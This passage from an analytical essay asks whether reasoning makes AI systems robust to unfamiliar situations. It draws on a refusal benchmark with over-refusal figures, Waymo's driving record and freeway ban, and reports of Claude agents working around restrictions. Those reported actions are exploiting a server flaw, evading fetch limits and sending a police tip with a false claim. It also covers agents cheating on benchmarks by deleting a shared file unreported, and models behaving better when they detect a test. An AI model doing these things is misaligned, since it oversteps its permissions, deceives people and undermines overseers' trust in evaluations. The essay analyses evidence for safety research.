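Most of the reasons in these studies are ethical, appealing to honesty, legitimate authority or the kind of character an AI should have. Some also mention effects, as in the warning about a larger power failure, but none of the comparisons tests the effect of that causal content separately. The closest available test uses a narrower decision, whether to answer a request.

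Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, argue that models refuse both too much and too little because they react to how a request sounds and neglect what an answer would cause. They built a benchmark of 600 requests, each pairing a background sentence that sounds alarming or innocent with a question that is dangerous or harmless to answer. A model that relies on alarming language fails whenever the tone of the background doesn't match the danger of answering.

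They fine-tuned two models on the same pool of prompts, using three sets of responses. The first set contained reasoning about what would happen if the model answered, the second contained general safety reasoning, and the third was the second set with the reasoning removed.

| Training responses | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless requests refused | Mistral-7B, harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B, harmless requests refused |
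|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| No reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

Both models answered fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones when trained to reason about consequences than when trained on general safety reasoning, so extra caution can't explain the improvement. However, the differences are only two to five percentage points, and all three kinds of training made the models refuse at least twice as many harmless requests as before. Both models refused considerably fewer harmless requests when trained to reason about consequences than when trained on answers alone, but they also answered more harmful ones.

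According to the paper, the model that wrote the reasoning about consequences was much larger than the one that wrote the general safety reasoning. This weakens the comparison, because some of the improvement may come from the larger model being a better writer.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the instructions to an existing model. They told Qwen and Mistral to consider either safety or consequences before answering. On Qwen, harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments succeeded 27% of the time with the consequences instruction, compared with 35% with the safety instruction. On Mistral, the rates were 48% and 59%. Both models also answered about four percentage points more of the harmless requests in XSTest when told to consider consequences. The consequences instruction had no clear benefit against attacks that add meaningless text or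 a special prefix. This makes sense if the causal content matters, since persuasive wording, unlike meaningless text, disguises what an answer would do.

These experiments still don't test whether the predicted consequences have to be accurate for the training to help. The filter selected responses for safety, not for the accuracy of their predictions. Researchers could test this by training another model on traces that reach the same decisions but predict false consequences. If that model did equally well on new requests, the benefit would not depend on accurate causal reasoning.

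Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen may already have much of the relevant knowledge. They trained a probe on its hidden representations, using only requests where the background and the question were both dangerous or both harmless. In the middle layers, the probe could tell dangerous questions from harmless ones almost perfectly, even when a dangerous question had a harmless background or the reverse. Qwen's answers often didn't reflect this distinction. Training on consequences may therefore work more by getting a model to use what it already represents than by teaching it what its answers would cause.

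## What the record of released systems can show

In experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time, but they also invent or select the test cases. Released systems encounter whatever happens on real roads and websites, so their records could be valuable evidence about distribution shift.

To measure what reasoning contributes, a company would have to compare how often two versions of a car or assistant fail when they differ only in their reasoning. The best-known figures come from other kinds of comparison. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares its cars with human drivers, and Gray Swan, which tests AI models for safety, compares models from different developers. In both cases, reasoning is only one of many possible differences.

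### The part reasoning plays in Waymo's cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers) to detect objects. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. Another component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path, which a separate program then checks.

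Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire with a clear lane beside it. The fast part may find enough room to pass, but the vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash scene. The company calls the model's contributions "hints" for situations far outside the car's usual training data. It considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive on their own.

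The hints need not be text. A diagram in Waymo's conference slides includes "rationales", so the system may also produce written reasons. The diagram doesn't show whether changing a rationale would change the car's path. The largest models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. The smaller model in the car may reason less well than the one in Waymo's examples.

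Neither of Waymo's two posts gives results for cars without the vision-language model. Waymo says it has compared some other designs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Thirumalai says that "pure end-to-end systems", which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. But the systems in that comparison differ in whether they have extra structure and safety checks, not necessarily in whether they reason. An end-to-end system can reason, and Axios notes that some of Waymo's rivals say theirs do.

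### Crash statistics and closed freeways

Waymo's slides also give its safety record for more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, its cars had 82 to 92% fewer crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags, depending on the type of crash.

The reduction is far too large to be chance, and it is good evidence that the whole system crashes less than people do on the roads where it operates. But unlike a human driver, a Waymo car has lidar and radar, follows a detailed map and is never impaired by alcohol. Any of these differences could account for much of the reduction.

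Most of those miles were probably also ordinary. If the vision-language model matters mainly when a vehicle is on fire or an officer is waving, it could prevent a disaster then and still have almost no effect on the average. DriveMind had the same limitation, because copying recent motion was nearly always good enough in its scenes.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. There had also been an incident with highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back the traffic behind them. The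 department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

The suspension does not contradict the crash statistics. A car that enters a closure without hitting anything does not add to the crash count, even though it endangers the people working there. A system can be very safe on average and still handle one unusual condition badly, like the warehouse robot that relied on vests.

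Closures and police traffic breaks seem to be the kind of scene in which Waymo expects its vision-language model to help, but the incidents do not necessarily show a failure of reasoning. The model may not have recognised the closure, in which case better training or better reasoning might help. It may have recognised the closure too late, which would be a problem of speed. Or it may have recognised the closure in time but not affected the planned path, which better reasoning would not fix. There might also have been more incidents without the model.

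The failures also recurred after the department had imposed an earlier restriction and Waymo had taken corrective steps following similar incidents in May. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 cars in June. If Waymo had trained the cars on more examples of closures, and they then failed at closures that looked different, that would be the problem reasoning is supposed to solve. If Waymo changed something else, such as how its maps record roadworks, the recurrence would have little to do with reasoning.

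### Claude's workarounds on real websites

Language models that act as agents have also done things their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

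In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. This text was part of the action, so it doesn't explain why the model sent the tip. Explaining that would require the reasoning trace that came before it, and there may not have been one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) calls Haiku 4.5 a "hybrid reasoning" model, which means it can either think before answering or answer at once.

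Anthropic has published more about the reasoning in some earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its September assessment of those incidents describes an experiment in which researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This experiment is more informative than an incident report because it is an intervention, though it concerns a single transcript from an exercise that instructed the model to attack. Anthropic also found that the models tried to stop the task in some of the original incidents, and their reasoning may have helped there.

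None of this evidence shows how often models work around restrictions. Anthropic's October report describes cases that the company found, but calculating a rate would also require the number of times Claude met a restriction and stopped. Anthropic trains its models on explanations of good conduct. The incidents don't establish that this training fails, since a model without it might have worked around far more restrictions.

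Incident counts can also be biased against models that reason. A model that writes "the site requires a token, so I'll look for another way in" is easier to catch than one that does the same thing without writing down its reasoning. If investigators search reasoning traces, they may find more incidents among reasoning models even when those models behave better.

Anthropic's immediate response did not depend on better reasoning. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another such measure, a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks the action before it runs.

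### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios, so Gray Swan can report cheating rates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

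| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's overview does not classify the models by whether or how long they reasoned before acting. If Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did reason, reasoning is not enough to prevent cheating. Even if they didn't, reasoning might not explain the gap between them and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the models also differ in size, data and safety training.

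Differences within one company are a little more informative. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and the cheating rates of Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. If the two Opus models reasoned to a similar extent, something else in their training caused a large difference in cheating. But the estimates are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

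The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models did much better, relative to the others, on a test of resistance to instructions planted in documents. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, longer thinking helped models resist such instructions. If the amount of reasoning explained the cheating scores, one would expect the same models to lead on both tests. The reversal suggests that the scores depend a good deal on what each developer trained its models to resist.

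A low score may also come from evaluation awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a scenario designed to tempt it to cheat. When the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative and chose this prompt because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But if a model can work out that it is in a test, better reasoning could lower its measured rate of cheating without making it more honest in real use.

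Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored the same on Gray Swan's test, but in peralice's own environments Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%.

### A record that would answer the question

The most direct field test would randomly assign trips to cars with and without reasoning, using the same sensors, maps and safety checks. A third group would be trained on reasoning traces but drive without generating any, like Chen and colleagues' robots. A fourth group would generate traces of the same length that describe the scene without explaining what causes what, to test whether causal content matters.

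Even a large fleet would struggle to measure small effects on crashes. Suppose that cars without reasoning have a injury crashes per million miles and cars with reasoning have b. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group has to drive about

7.84 · (a + b) / (a − b)² million miles.

For systems without reasoning, the table uses a rate of one injury crash per million miles, a round number chosen for illustration. In the last two rows, a tenth of the crashes happen in unfamiliar scenes.

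| Effect of reasoning | Crashes counted | Miles needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Halves all crashes | All | 47 million |
| Prevents 10% of all crashes | All | 1.5 billion |
| Halves crashes in unfamiliar scenes only | All | 6.1 billion |
| Halves crashes in unfamiliar scenes only | Those in unfamiliar scenes | 470 million |

Waymo's 170 million miles, split between two groups, would be enough only for the first row. The last two rows describe the same benefit, but counting only the relevant crashes reduces the distance needed by a factor of 13. A company would therefore have to classify scenes by how much they differ from its training data before it knows how the car behaved. It could learn faster from more frequent events, such as entering a closure. It would need to publish how many closures its cars encountered and how often they stopped unnecessarily.

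It would be hard to justify putting a car on the road without a component that may prevent accidents. A company could instead drive with the full system while a version without reasoning makes its own plans but doesn't control the car. Whenever the two plans differed, the company could simulate what would have happened under each. Waymo already uses closed-loop simulation in which other traffic reacts to the car, so it appears to have much of what it would need. The results would depend on the simulator's accuracy, which is hardest to establish for unusual scenes.

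The same test costs less to run on language models. A developer could copy the websites from its incident reports into a closed environment and run a hybrid model on the same tasks many times, with thinking on and off. It would publish how often the model encountered a restriction and whether it stopped, asked for permission or worked around it. For runs with thinking, researchers could delete the sentence that justifies the workaround, or replace it with one that describes the likely harm, and let the model continue. To detect excess caution, the developer would also have to include tasks that the model could complete legitimately.
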